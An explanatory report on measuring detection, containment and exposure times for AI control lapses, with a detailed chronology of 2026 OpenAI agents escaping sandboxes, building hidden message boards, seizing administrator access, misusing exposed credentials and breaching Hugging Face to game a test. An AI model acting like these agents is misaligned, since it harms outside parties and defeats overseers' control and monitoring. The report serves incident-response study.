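# Measuring the response to temporary losses of AI control: detection time, containment time and blast radius

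## What a temporary loss of control is, and where the response metrics come from

An AI agent is a model that uses tools (a command line, a browser, a database login) to carry out a task over many steps. Agents sometimes do things that nobody allowed, such as deleting data that a user told them to leave alone or spending money without asking. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When people notice and stop such behaviour, three quantities describe the response: how long they took to notice, how long they then took to stop the agent, and how much the agent affected in the meantime.

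None of these quantities is new. Computer security teams time their handling of break-ins, and reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, do the same for outages. But a break-in involves an outsider and an outage involves something broken, and there may be neither when an organisation loses control of its own AI system, which works through access the organisation gave it. The measures therefore need new definitions before anyone can apply them to AI systems.

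A temporary loss of control, or *control lapse*, is a period in which an AI system acts outside the limits set by the people responsible for it, before they stop it or regain control. Those people may work for the *developer*, the organisation that trains a model and may also run it internally, or for a *deployer*, an organisation that uses someone else's model in its own systems. The limits can come from an instruction, a set of permissions or a written policy. The definition doesn't depend on the system's motive or on whether it causes damage. It covers an agent that exceeds its limits because it misread an instruction as well as one that read the instruction correctly and ignored it.

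### Narrower and wider meanings

Much of the literature uses "loss of control" for something far worse than a temporary loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". It adds that expert opinion on the likelihood of these scenarios varies greatly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a similar criterion, "no clear path to regaining control", and includes both systems that undermine human control and humans who passively give it up. Neither definition covers an episode that ends when an engineer stops the system.

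Other definitions are much broader. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which accompanies the EU AI Act, describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that a literal reading of "reliably direct" covers incidents that have already happened. In one, a coding agent wiped an entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, bought a product when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still. Its list of qualifying behaviour includes operating "beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators", which would cover nearly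 every control lapse.

Stix and colleagues propose three grades instead of a single definition. *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the main example. To find the boundaries, they read 130 works, identified 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. Eight were Bounded and four, all extinction scenarios, were Strict. None had an estimated cost below about $1.4 billion, the inflation-adjusted loss at which US officials count a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. They infer from this that Deviation is not really loss of control, and they set it aside for the rest of their work.

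The database deletion and the Operator purchase both count as Deviations under this scheme, so ordinary control lapses fall in the grade that Stix and colleagues leave undeveloped. Their inference fairly describes what researchers write about, but researchers write scenarios about catastrophes because catastrophes worry them, so the absence of small events from that literature is weak evidence about how to classify them. The scheme is also hard to use for measuring responses, because one dollar estimate stands in for both of its axes, severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the event is to interrupt). Stix and colleagues reason that events which take longer to stop cost more, though they grant that the proxy is imperfect. That may hold for blackouts and recessions, but a single estimate erases the difference between a short, very costly event and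 a long, cheap one.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the 2026 safety report's definition and uses "sub-LOC" for incidents that fall short of it, in which AI systems show degraded oversight or partial failures, "but a straightforward path to regaining full control remains available". Sub-LOC is close to a control lapse, but it covers only accidental incidents that move slowly and in which AI is not deeply embedded in infrastructure. The paper separately classifies a system that works against its operators but lacks the means to cause them serious trouble as a "nuisance rogue". A control lapse can be either kind of incident, and it can be fast.

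According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), writers on the subject often do not define control. We can identify a control lapse without a theory of control by checking whether an action fell outside stated limits, but this works only if someone has stated them. If an operator tells an agent to get the software working without saying what it may access or change, two reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a lapse occurred.

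### Temporary only in hindsight

Nobody can tell during a control lapse that it is temporary. The definitions above classify events by how hard it proved to regain control, which the people responsible don't yet know while the event is under way. An agent accessing a system without authorization looks the same in the first minute whether an engineer will stop it in the tenth or nobody will stop it for a week. Until the lapse ends, the time elapsed is only a lower bound on its duration.

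Even afterwards, the judgement that a loss of control was temporary is provisional. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops an incident, from threat neutralisation, which removes the cause, and warns that lifting containment without neutralising the threat recreates the original situation. The example given is a hypothetical system that has hidden copies of itself and restarts them when it finds the restrictions easing. More ordinarily, someone restores an agent's access without changing its instructions or fixing the flaw, and the agent does the same thing again. A *relapse* is a new control lapse by the same systems after people thought containment was complete.

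The start of a loss of control can be as unclear as its end. Stix and colleagues describe loss of control as a "creeping problem", in which people may struggle to say when control was lost. A team that waits to classify an event before recording times will therefore probably end up with none.

### The incident-response lifecycle

The vocabulary for timing a response comes largely from computer security. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a guide to handling security incidents. Its 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, whose lessons fed back into preparation. In the current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replace the cycle with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect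 cover ongoing preparation. The response itself consists of Detect (finding and analysing possible attacks), Respond (acting on them) and Recover (restoring what the incident affected). They say they made the change because incidents in 2012 were relatively rare and narrow, and teams usually finished with one in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months.

Two of their distinctions matter for AI systems. The first is between events and incidents. An *event* is any observable occurrence on a computer system, and most events are harmless. An *incident* exists, for administrative purposes, once someone declares that events meet the organisation's criteria. Responders can therefore separately measure the time between the first sign of trouble and that declaration. The second distinction is between containment (preventing an incident from expanding), eradication (removing the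 ways in and the means of staying in) and recovery (returning to normal operation). Recovery may start while the response is still going on, so the useful time to record is when recovery ends.

### Mean times, dwell time and blast radius

Practitioners measure how long the stages of this lifecycle take. *Mean time to detect* is the average time from an incident's start to its discovery. *Mean time to contain* is the average time from discovery to the point where the incident stops spreading, and *mean time to recover* is the average time until normal service is restored. *Dwell time* is how long an intruder spends inside a network before the defenders find out.

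Teams define these metrics differently. Some start the recovery clock at the failure and others at the alert. The R in the common abbreviation MTTR can stand for repair, respond, resolve or recover, and some people extend dwell time until the intruder is removed. Nelson and colleagues list performance measures among the usual elements of an incident-response policy, but their glossary doesn't define any of these terms. Two companies can therefore publish the same figure under the same name after timing different things. Averaging causes a further problem when a few lapses last far longer than the rest.

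*Blast radius* is a term from explosives that reliability engineers adopted for the part of a service that one failure or one bad change can take down, such as a single server or every customer in a region. They limit it by design, for instance by installing new software on a few machines before the rest. After an outage, people also use the term for what the failure actually affected. What an AI agent could affect and what it does affect can differ greatly, so this report uses two terms. *Blast radius* means the systems, data, credentials and people that a lapse actually affected, and *reachable scope* means everything the system could have affected with the access it held or gained.

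### The timeline

Five moments mark out a control lapse:

- *Onset* is the moment the lapse begins, under a stated rule for what counts as beginning.
- *First signal* is the earliest alert or human observation that reflected the lapse, whether or not anyone understood it.
- *Recognition* is the moment a responsible person understands that the AI system is acting outside its limits.
- *Containment* is the moment the system can no longer take unauthorised actions. This is stricter than NIST's sense of the word: a system that has stopped spreading but can still act is not contained.
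- *Recovery* comes after containment and ends when people have repaired the damage and normal service has returned.

Every interval is one of these moments minus an earlier one.

| Interval | Subtraction |
|---|---|
| Signal delay | first signal − onset |
| Recognition delay | recognition − first signal |
| Detection time | recognition − onset |
| Containment time | containment − recognition |
| Exposure time | containment − onset |
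| Recovery time | end of recovery − containment |

Detection time is therefore signal delay plus recognition delay, and exposure time is detection time plus containment time. Measuring the two delays separately helps explain why detection was slow. A long signal delay points to missing monitoring, while a long recognition delay means that the evidence was there but nobody read or understood it. More alerts may well lengthen the recognition delay.

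### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A failure in an automated system without AI can illustrate the timeline. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, used a program called an order router to send customers' orders to the market in pieces. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the router sent out a flood of unintended orders. The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order in its case against the firm.

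Knight had been installing new code on the router's eight servers in stages since 27 July. A technician missed one server, and no second person checked the work. That server still held old code the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new type of order activated it. An earlier change had disconnected the old code from the counter that tracked when an order had been filled, so it kept sending orders. The router sent millions of orders to market in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. These produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 trades a second, and left Knight with unintended holdings of about $3.5 billion in stock and unintended short positions of $3.15 billion. The firm lost more than $460 million.

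From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails naming the router and the error before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the open, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, and no automatic stop enforced it. The account also collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where this one came from. The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was installed correctly, and those servers began to malfunction as well.

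If onset is the first unwanted order to reach the market, at or very near the open, exposure time is about 45 minutes. The SEC does not say when anyone at Knight understood that the router was out of bounds, so recognition lies somewhere between 9:30 and about 10:15. If it came five minutes in, detection time was 5 minutes and containment time 40; if it came forty minutes in, detection time was 40 minutes and containment time 5. Exposure time is the same in both cases, so it can be estimated without knowing exactly when recognition occurred, which helps because recognition happens in someone's mind.

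The exposure time depends on the onset rule. If the lapse began with the first error message at 8:01, exposure time rises to about 134 minutes, including nearly an hour and a half before the first bad trade. If it began with the botched installation, exposure time is measured in days. The rule also changes how the e-mails are classified. Under the 8:01 rule, they are the first signal, and signal delay is close to zero. Under the 9:30 rule, they are a warning before the lapse, and treating them as the first signal would wrongly give a signal delay of minus 89 minutes. Each rule is defensible, but a figure is nearly useless if it is published without its rule.

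The blast radius extended well past Knight. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, and other investors got better or worse prices as a result. Reachable scope is harder to state because Knight had no firm-wide capital threshold that would have cut the router off. The figure of 154 stocks covers only those affected by the time people stopped it. The harm continued after containment because the firm still held the positions when the orders stopped, and it took its loss on them.

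The SEC criticized Knight, among other things, for having no clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. This criticism concerns containment time, although the SEC didn't use that term. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### What changes when the system is one's own AI

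Like an AI agent, Knight's router had valid access, which is awkward for security monitoring because much of it is designed to detect people who should not be there. Nelson and colleagues follow US statute in defining an incident as an occurrence that jeopardises information or systems "without lawful authority", or that violates law, security policy or acceptable-use policy. All seven of their examples involve an attacker. An agent using its own login fits the part about policy violations better than the part about lawful authority. Dwell time is measured from the moment of entry, but the onset for such an agent has to be its first action outside its limits, and someone must have written those limits down in a form that reviewers can check against a log. The nearest precedent in security is the malicious insider, an employee who abuses legitimate access.

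An agent can also appear to work normally during a lapse. Knight's router produced error messages and a position of billions of dollars in an account meant for two million, but Operator completed an ordinary purchase that presumably looked to the shop like any other sale. Stix and colleagues also mention AI systems that cheat to get high scores on tests, where the visible result is a success. Monitoring for errors and outages will miss these cases, so nobody will recognize the lapse until someone compares what the agent did with what its instructions allowed.

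An AI system may also adapt to the response. Security staff are used to this from human intruders, but it is new to reliability engineers, because a faulty router does not react when someone tries to switch it off. Gruetzemacher bases a response scheme on this difference. Accidental incidents call for circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs set up beforehand, like the ones that halt a falling stock market. In adversarial incidents, people escalate measures step by step and keep them in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. It is uncertain how far today's systems belong in the adversarial group. The scheming, deception and resistance to shutdown that Gruetzemacher cites come from research demonstrations, and the scheme is for catastrophes. Even mild adaptation matters for timing, though. The clock should stop when a measure has worked, which may be well after someone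 took it, and somebody has to test that it worked. This also holds when the system does not adapt, as Knight's repair on the seven servers shows.

Speed is the least novel of the differences, since no one could have read Knight's trades as they happened either. But those trades were all of one kind, and the size of a position was enough to summarize them. An agent's output mixes commands, messages and written reasoning, and whether it stays within its limits depends on what it means, so a person or another model has to read it. Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could happen faster than human decision cycles, in which case certain kinds of containment could not happen in time.

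*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, examined how ready governments and developers were for such incidents. It defines loss of control broadly, as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences. The study found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited independent checking, and models may behave differently when tested. The study judged firewalls, malware detection and similar safeguards essential but possibly insufficient. It recommends that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols, and that governments consider mandatory reporting.

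Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. If they are right, containment time depends on detection time, because a system that has had longer to spread takes longer to stop. The formula for exposure time adds the two as though they were independent, but detecting a system an hour sooner may reduce exposure by more than an hour.

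## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident in order of time

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the best-documented control lapse so far, was the second of two connected episodes. In the first, between May and early July, agents inside OpenAI found ways to leave each other messages, reach the internet and take over a server. OpenAI responded by rebuilding that server. Agents then got online again through the rebuilt server and broke into Hugging Face.

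### The three accounts

The longest chronology is OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026. It covers 20 April to 29 July and ends with a table of events, most of them timed to the minute. Some of the events that matter most for measuring the response, including an alert on 27 June and the shutdowns in late July, appear only in the text, not in the table.

Hugging Face published two accounts of the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, when the company still didn't know which model had attacked it. "Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion", published on 27 July, reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July (all times in this section are UTC). The blogger skybrian reposted long extracts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, including a description of the evidence.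 While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside system the agents had used as a base, and it matched these against its own platform's logs. OpenAI did not supply this evidence, so it is a useful check on OpenAI's version.

The third account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They worked from the agents' written reasoning and messages to one another. OpenAI set the period they covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

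The three accounts therefore overlap only from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI is the only source for the first episode and for every alert, judgement and shutdown inside the company. Anyone calculating OpenAI's detection and containment times would have to use those events.

### First episode: April to 7 July

OpenAI trains and tests its models in sandboxes, closed environments that isolate agents from the rest of the company's systems. Agents in many sandboxes could install software from one shared internal package server, which ran JFrog's Artifactory. Some runs also allowed limited web access through a controlled gateway, while others were supposed to have no internet access, so whether an agent broke a limit by going online depends on its run.

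| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April, 07:59 | Agents write a file to the package server, the earliest such write on record |
| 8 May | An agent whose task requires files on the internet, which it cannot reach, tries to get there through the server and fails |
| 12 May, 17:06 | An agent leaves a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file |
| 13 May | Other agents begin to find such notes and write their own |
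| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents reach the internet through the server |
| 26 May, 20:04 | Other agents, using the web gateway, write a file to Hugging Face under someone else's account |
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team observes an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4 June, 17:43 | Agents send what OpenAI's table also lists as a first external request through the server |
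| 11 June | OpenAI starts training a new, highly persistent research model |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents obtain administrator access to the server, then create two administrator accounts |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports a port sweep, a scan for machines that accept connections; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 29 June, 04:55 | Agents run their own commands on the server |
| 4 July, late | The server goes down under the agents' activity |
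| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident |
| 6 July, 01:16 | OpenAI brings a rebuilt server online |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |

The entry for 11 June comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a developer's summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August. The other entries in the table come from OpenAI's report.

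OpenAI's table lists two "first" requests to the outside world. The 26 May entry records the first outside request through the package server, which established the server as a relay to arbitrary external hosts. The 4 June entry records the first such request to an "arbitrary destination". OpenAI does not explain the difference. The agents may have been able to reach only certain addresses in May and any address in June, though the May entry's mention of arbitrary hosts doesn't fit that reading. According to the report's main text, the agents had successfully accessed the internet by 26 May, so that is the better date for the first unintended access. It remains unclear whether unrestricted access also began then or on 4 June.

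That same evening, the agents used login tokens that other people had left exposed in public, and they set up small relay programs on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI attributes this to an unrelated research workload and has found no evidence linking it to the July intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed. It was still an unauthorised use of an outside company's service, some weeks before Hugging Face's own chronology begins. Even earlier, on 13 May, an agent that was allowed to browse the web searched Hugging Face with a stranger's exposed token, which it presumably was not allowed to use.

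The first notes are also hard to classify. The agents posted them to the package server using shared credentials that OpenAI had provided, without exploiting any flaw. A reviewer could call this a breach because OpenAI meant the server for installing software, or could wait until the agents clearly broke a network rule.

OpenAI doesn't give an exact date for the internal team's observation in late May, identify the team, or say what it did with the information. By 27 June, some of the activity came from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Responders that day traced the port sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that stopping the run was not required.

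On 5 July, after the outage, responders discovered the agents' administrator-level takeover, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Yet OpenAI says that the existence of the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time", which is hard to reconcile with the June finding. They could both be true if nobody passed the finding upward, an ordinary failure in a large organisation, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. A chronology that records only what "OpenAI" knew would hide the fact that people in one part of the company knew in June what its security leaders did not know in July.

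The rebuild closed the route that the agents had used to become administrators. OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new research workloads and reported the flaw to JFrog. Three attempts to reach external addresses through the new server failed on 6 July, and the tests resumed the next day.

These repairs did not affect the model behind the second episode, which OpenAI had trained while the message board and the unintended internet access were still available. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that training had rewarded agents for improvising such channels. OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea of a message board during the July tests. If so, the second episode was more a recurrence of the first than a separate accident.

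### Second episode: the agents reach Hugging Face

In an ExploitGym task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The instructions allow no other method. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards in its public products, to measure the models' full capabilities. Many of the tasks may have been impossible, since 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own trials. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

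The agents were trying to get passing scores on tasks that many of them had concluded were impossible. Wijk and colleagues, who studied their reasoning, think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI says the aim was to find the solutions online.

Some of the times in the table below come from Hugging Face's reconstruction, as summarized by the IT company noze in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

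| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents write to a new message board on the server |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 9 July, 04:01 or 08:30 | Agents run commands on an outside system, which becomes their base |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Agents find 14 exposed Hugging Face login tokens and share them on the board |
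| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face machine discloses internal data to the agents |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run commands on a Hugging Face worker, one of the machines that process datasets |
| 11 July, 22:43 or around midnight | Agents gain administrator access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure |
| 12 July, early | Many agent runs end at the same time |
| 13 July, 08:46 | Agents again gain administrator access to OpenAI's package server |
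| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction, after its staff cut network access |

Hugging Face's window starts at 02:28 on 9 July, but the agents were not yet inside its systems then. They spent the first two days scouting and working on their outside base, a customer's application hosted by the cloud company Modal. OpenAI and the METR and Redwood investigators date the start of the attack itself to 11 July.

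The accounts differ on when commands first ran on the outside base. Hugging Face puts this at 04:01, as does Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), another summary of the reconstruction. OpenAI's table puts the first execution at 08:30, limited administrator-level access at 11:34 and a full interactive session only at 20:16. The earlier time seems more credible because Hugging Face was reading logs from the base itself, and it is much easier to miss an early command than to log one that never ran. OpenAI's table also lists agents sharing a method for getting in at 03:32, which is consistent with the earlier time. The accounts differ by less on administrator access at Hugging Face, which the reconstruction puts at 22:43 on 11 July and OpenAI's text puts around midnight, if both describe the same event.

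OpenAI's single entry for the start of the message board, at 16:01, could refer to either of two boards. Wijk and colleagues date the first message on the main board to the evening of 8 July and mention a different, little-used board that agents had started about five hours earlier. The investigators had to reconstruct most of their times because the transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so their account is more reliable for the order of events than for exact times.

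The evidence on the overall course of the attack is largely consistent. Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions on 11 July, far more than on any other day, and message board traffic also peaked that day. Wijk and colleagues report that by that afternoon most of the agents then using the board had joined the attack, roughly 700 in all.

Activity dropped sharply on 12 July, when a large fraction of the runs ended together, including those of all the coordinating agents the investigators had identified. The investigators don't know why the runs ended. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone there had noticed the attack by then, so the drop can't be attributed to a response. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. This is the firmest date in the sequence because Hugging Face reports it and the agents' transcripts show them losing access that day.

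Hugging Face's two accounts of how it caught the intrusion differ in emphasis. On 16 July, it disclosed that AI-assisted software had connected separate warning signs and flagged the compromise. In its later reconstruction, as summarised by noze, several security tools had produced signals, but nobody had connected them while the attack was running. The simplest explanation consistent with both accounts is that the signals were connected late. The disclosure gives the time of detection only as "earlier this week".

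The company also appears to have edited the reconstruction after publication. In skybrian's extracts, the five customer datasets that the agents opened contain solutions to cybersecurity challenges. In the version in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, posted on 3 August, names and files only "suggest a connection" to the challenges and their solutions. noze's summary also has the firmer wording, so the more cautious version is probably the later one. The change doesn't affect any timestamp, but it weakens the claim that the agents obtained the solutions.

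### Discovery and shutdown: 16 to 29 July

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity connected with the package server |
| 19 July, 15:59 | Agents take control of the machine underneath the server |
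| 19 July, 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete that administrator account |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and blocks ExploitGym from running |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 23 July | OpenAI has reports that all workloads on the research model's family are shut down, and has locked the models away |
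| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a further checkpoint (a saved version) of the same family |

OpenAI's table has no entries between the morning of 13 July and the alert on 19 July. This is the largest gap in the public chronology, but there is evidence that the agents were active during it. The copy of the message board that OpenAI gave to the METR and Redwood investigators has entries dated up to 19 July, though the investigators did not analyse any after the 13th. Willison's summary of the Black Hat talk also treats the attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure as one stretch from 8 to 19 July.

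OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face was somewhat coincidental, because it wrote as a possible victim. Willison lists the contact under 16 July, together with Hugging Face's disclosure, but OpenAI's report dates it to 17 July. The report is the better source because Willison was grouping events from a video.

The alert on 19 July came from agents' activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI describes this activity as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Also that day, agents running on yet another internal model found access material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to make themselves administrators again. When the alert arrived, OpenAI had no indication that it was connected to the attack in the news.

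The next day, OpenAI and Hugging Face learned that they had been investigating the same intrusion. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It told OpenAI that its investigation had also found the outside account and the address of OpenAI's package server.

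The report is unclear about when OpenAI began to stop the agents. Its introduction dates the "initial containment measures" to 20 July, after the agents had been linked to Hugging Face, but its table lists responders stopping runs at 17:37 on 19 July, before anyone had made that link. These are probably different steps in one process, since OpenAI did not fully block new launches until the 20th. However, a reader who relied on the introduction would date the start of the response a day late.

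The end of the incident is no clearer. OpenAI ordered a stop to training and use of the research model on 25 July, which is odd if every workload on the model family had already shut down by 23 July. The later order may mainly have concerned derived models, or it may have formalised what staff had already done. In any case, the 23 July shutdown was incomplete, because OpenAI later found another checkpoint from the same family, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

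## Detection time: from the first breach of limits to recognition

Detection time runs from onset to recognition, and both dates are open to argument. In the first of the two OpenAI episodes, the agents went undetected for between 9 and 76 days, depending on what counts as onset. Recognition may have come before an incident was formally opened on 5 July, in which case the figure could be much smaller.

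### Three rules for onset

An investigator can measure detection time from the first unauthorised attempt, the first successful unauthorised action, or the first effect outside the organisation.

The *attempt rule* suits people who design monitoring or study what a model is inclined to do, because a failed attempt may be the only warning before a successful one. But it penalises good record-keeping, because a company that logs every blocked request will find earlier onsets, and so report longer detection times, than a company that logs none. It also dates the start of a lapse to a time when the limits were still holding.

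The *success rule* is the best default for comparing responses because a successful action usually leaves a trace, and from then on the system is doing something the people responsible meant to prevent.

The *outside-effect rule* suits victims and regulators. The affected party often has its own logs, so the developer can't decide the onset date alone. But under this rule, a lapse that stays inside the organisation has no onset. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's package server on 26 June, considered by itself, would be one example.

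Several events from May show that the rules are hard to apply. On 8 May, an agent tried to get online through the package server and failed. A lapse had then begun under the attempt rule but not under the success rule, because the network boundary held. However, OpenAI reports that the agent incidentally left a file on the server. If the limit was "use this server only to install software", leaving that file was a successful breach. By the same standard, the lapse began on 20 April, when agents first wrote a file there.

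The note of 12 May is harder to classify, because the agent posted it with credentials that OpenAI had issued. The post conflicted only with the purpose of the server, and OpenAI's account doesn't show that anyone had written that purpose down as a limit. It therefore seems better to record the note as a warning before the lapse, like the e-mails at Knight Capital before the market opened.

The next day's search of Hugging Face with a stranger's login token is easier to classify. It was unauthorised even without a written instruction forbidding it, because OpenAI had no right to permit the token's use. In September, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that agents had also taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts and, from 13 May, had used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed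 Hugging Face for weaknesses*, which carries reporting by Reuters. He and other researchers thought this resembled a search for a way in, but they stressed that there was no evidence of a breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers think the activity went further than OpenAI had described.

In either version, agents affected an outside service on 13 May, thirteen days before they first got online through the package server. An attempt, a success and an outside effect need not happen in that order if they concern different limits. The agent on 13 May broke a limit on whose credentials it could use, while the agents on 26 May broke a limit on network access. Anyone reporting an onset therefore has to name the limit as well as the rule.

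Sometimes there is no clear limit to breach. In another training task, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post on a mock social media site and required the post's "updated" time to show a particular value. The site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the time. It received a reward for this. OpenAI now treats the behaviour as out of scope, but it had required that result, and nothing in its description of the task rules out the agent's method. OpenAI acknowledges that developers sometimes want agents to take shortcuts, which makes the boundary difficult to draw.

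If no limit was set beforehand, a reviewer who picks an onset is writing the limit after the fact. Logging the event as unclassified and leaving it out of the timing figures is more honest. Developers could avoid most of these cases by setting a few limits that apply to every task, such as bans on agents using other people's credentials or raising their own privileges.

For the first episode, the choice of onset changes the answer by more than two months:

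| Onset | Date and time (UTC) | Time until 5 July, 19:50 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write a file to the package server | 20 April, 07:59 | 76 days 12 hours |
| Failed attempt to get online | 8 May | about 58 days |
| First known effect on an outside service | 13 May | about 53 days |
| Agents get online through the server | 26 May, 18:24 | 40 days 1 hour |
| Agents gain administrator access | 26 June, 20:15 | 8 days 24 hours, less 25 minutes |

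The figures worth quoting are in the last two rows, about 40 days for the agents' unintended internet access and about 9 days for their control of the server.

### Signal delay and recognition delay in the first episode

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of what its agents were doing before the incident was opened. The monitoring tool's alert about a port sweep came on 27 June, the day after the agents became administrators. OpenAI doesn't give the time of the alert, so it can only be placed between 4 and 28 hours after onset. The incident was opened roughly eight or nine days after the alert, so recognition delay made up at least 87 per cent of the detection time.

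The 40-day interval divides even more unevenly between signal delay and recognition delay. Around the time of the 26 May breakthrough, an internal team observed some forbidden internet access and agents using the message board. If that was the first signal, signal delay was a few days at most and recognition delay was about five weeks. More sensors would have done little to shorten the recognition delay, because OpenAI needed someone to understand what the existing signals meant and pass that on.

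These calculations use 5 July as the date of recognition, which is debatable. Responders had already traced the alert to the agents and found their message board on 27 June. If they understood that this was outside the agents' limits and still let the run continue, recognition came that day, detection took about a day, and the following eight days count as containment time. If they thought it was normal behaviour for a hacking test, recognition came later. The same question arises about the team in May, because OpenAI used the word "disallowed" in August and the team may not have used it at the time.

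Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Only the first failure adds to detection time, because failing to act on a sign comes after recognising it. The total exposure is the same either way, but the remedies differ. People who misread an alert need better criteria, while people who read it correctly and carry on need a rule about when to stop. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but did not say which kind of failure it meant.

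Even on 5 July, detection depended a good deal on luck. Responders found the agents' administrator accounts while investigating the outage. If the agents had been less busy, the server might have stayed up and the accounts might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### The second episode, and attribution

In the second episode the pattern reversed. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server at 00:06 on 8 July, and the monitoring tool raised its alert about 11.5 days later, at 12:03 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 that day, so recognition came at most five and a half hours after the alert, and total detection time was between 11.5 and 11.7 days.

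Other onset rules give somewhat different detection times, measured here to the alert. The time is nearly 13 days from three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, if agents made them. It is a little over 10 days from the first command on the outside base that agents took over on 9 July, and about 8.3 days from the first disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data on 11 July.

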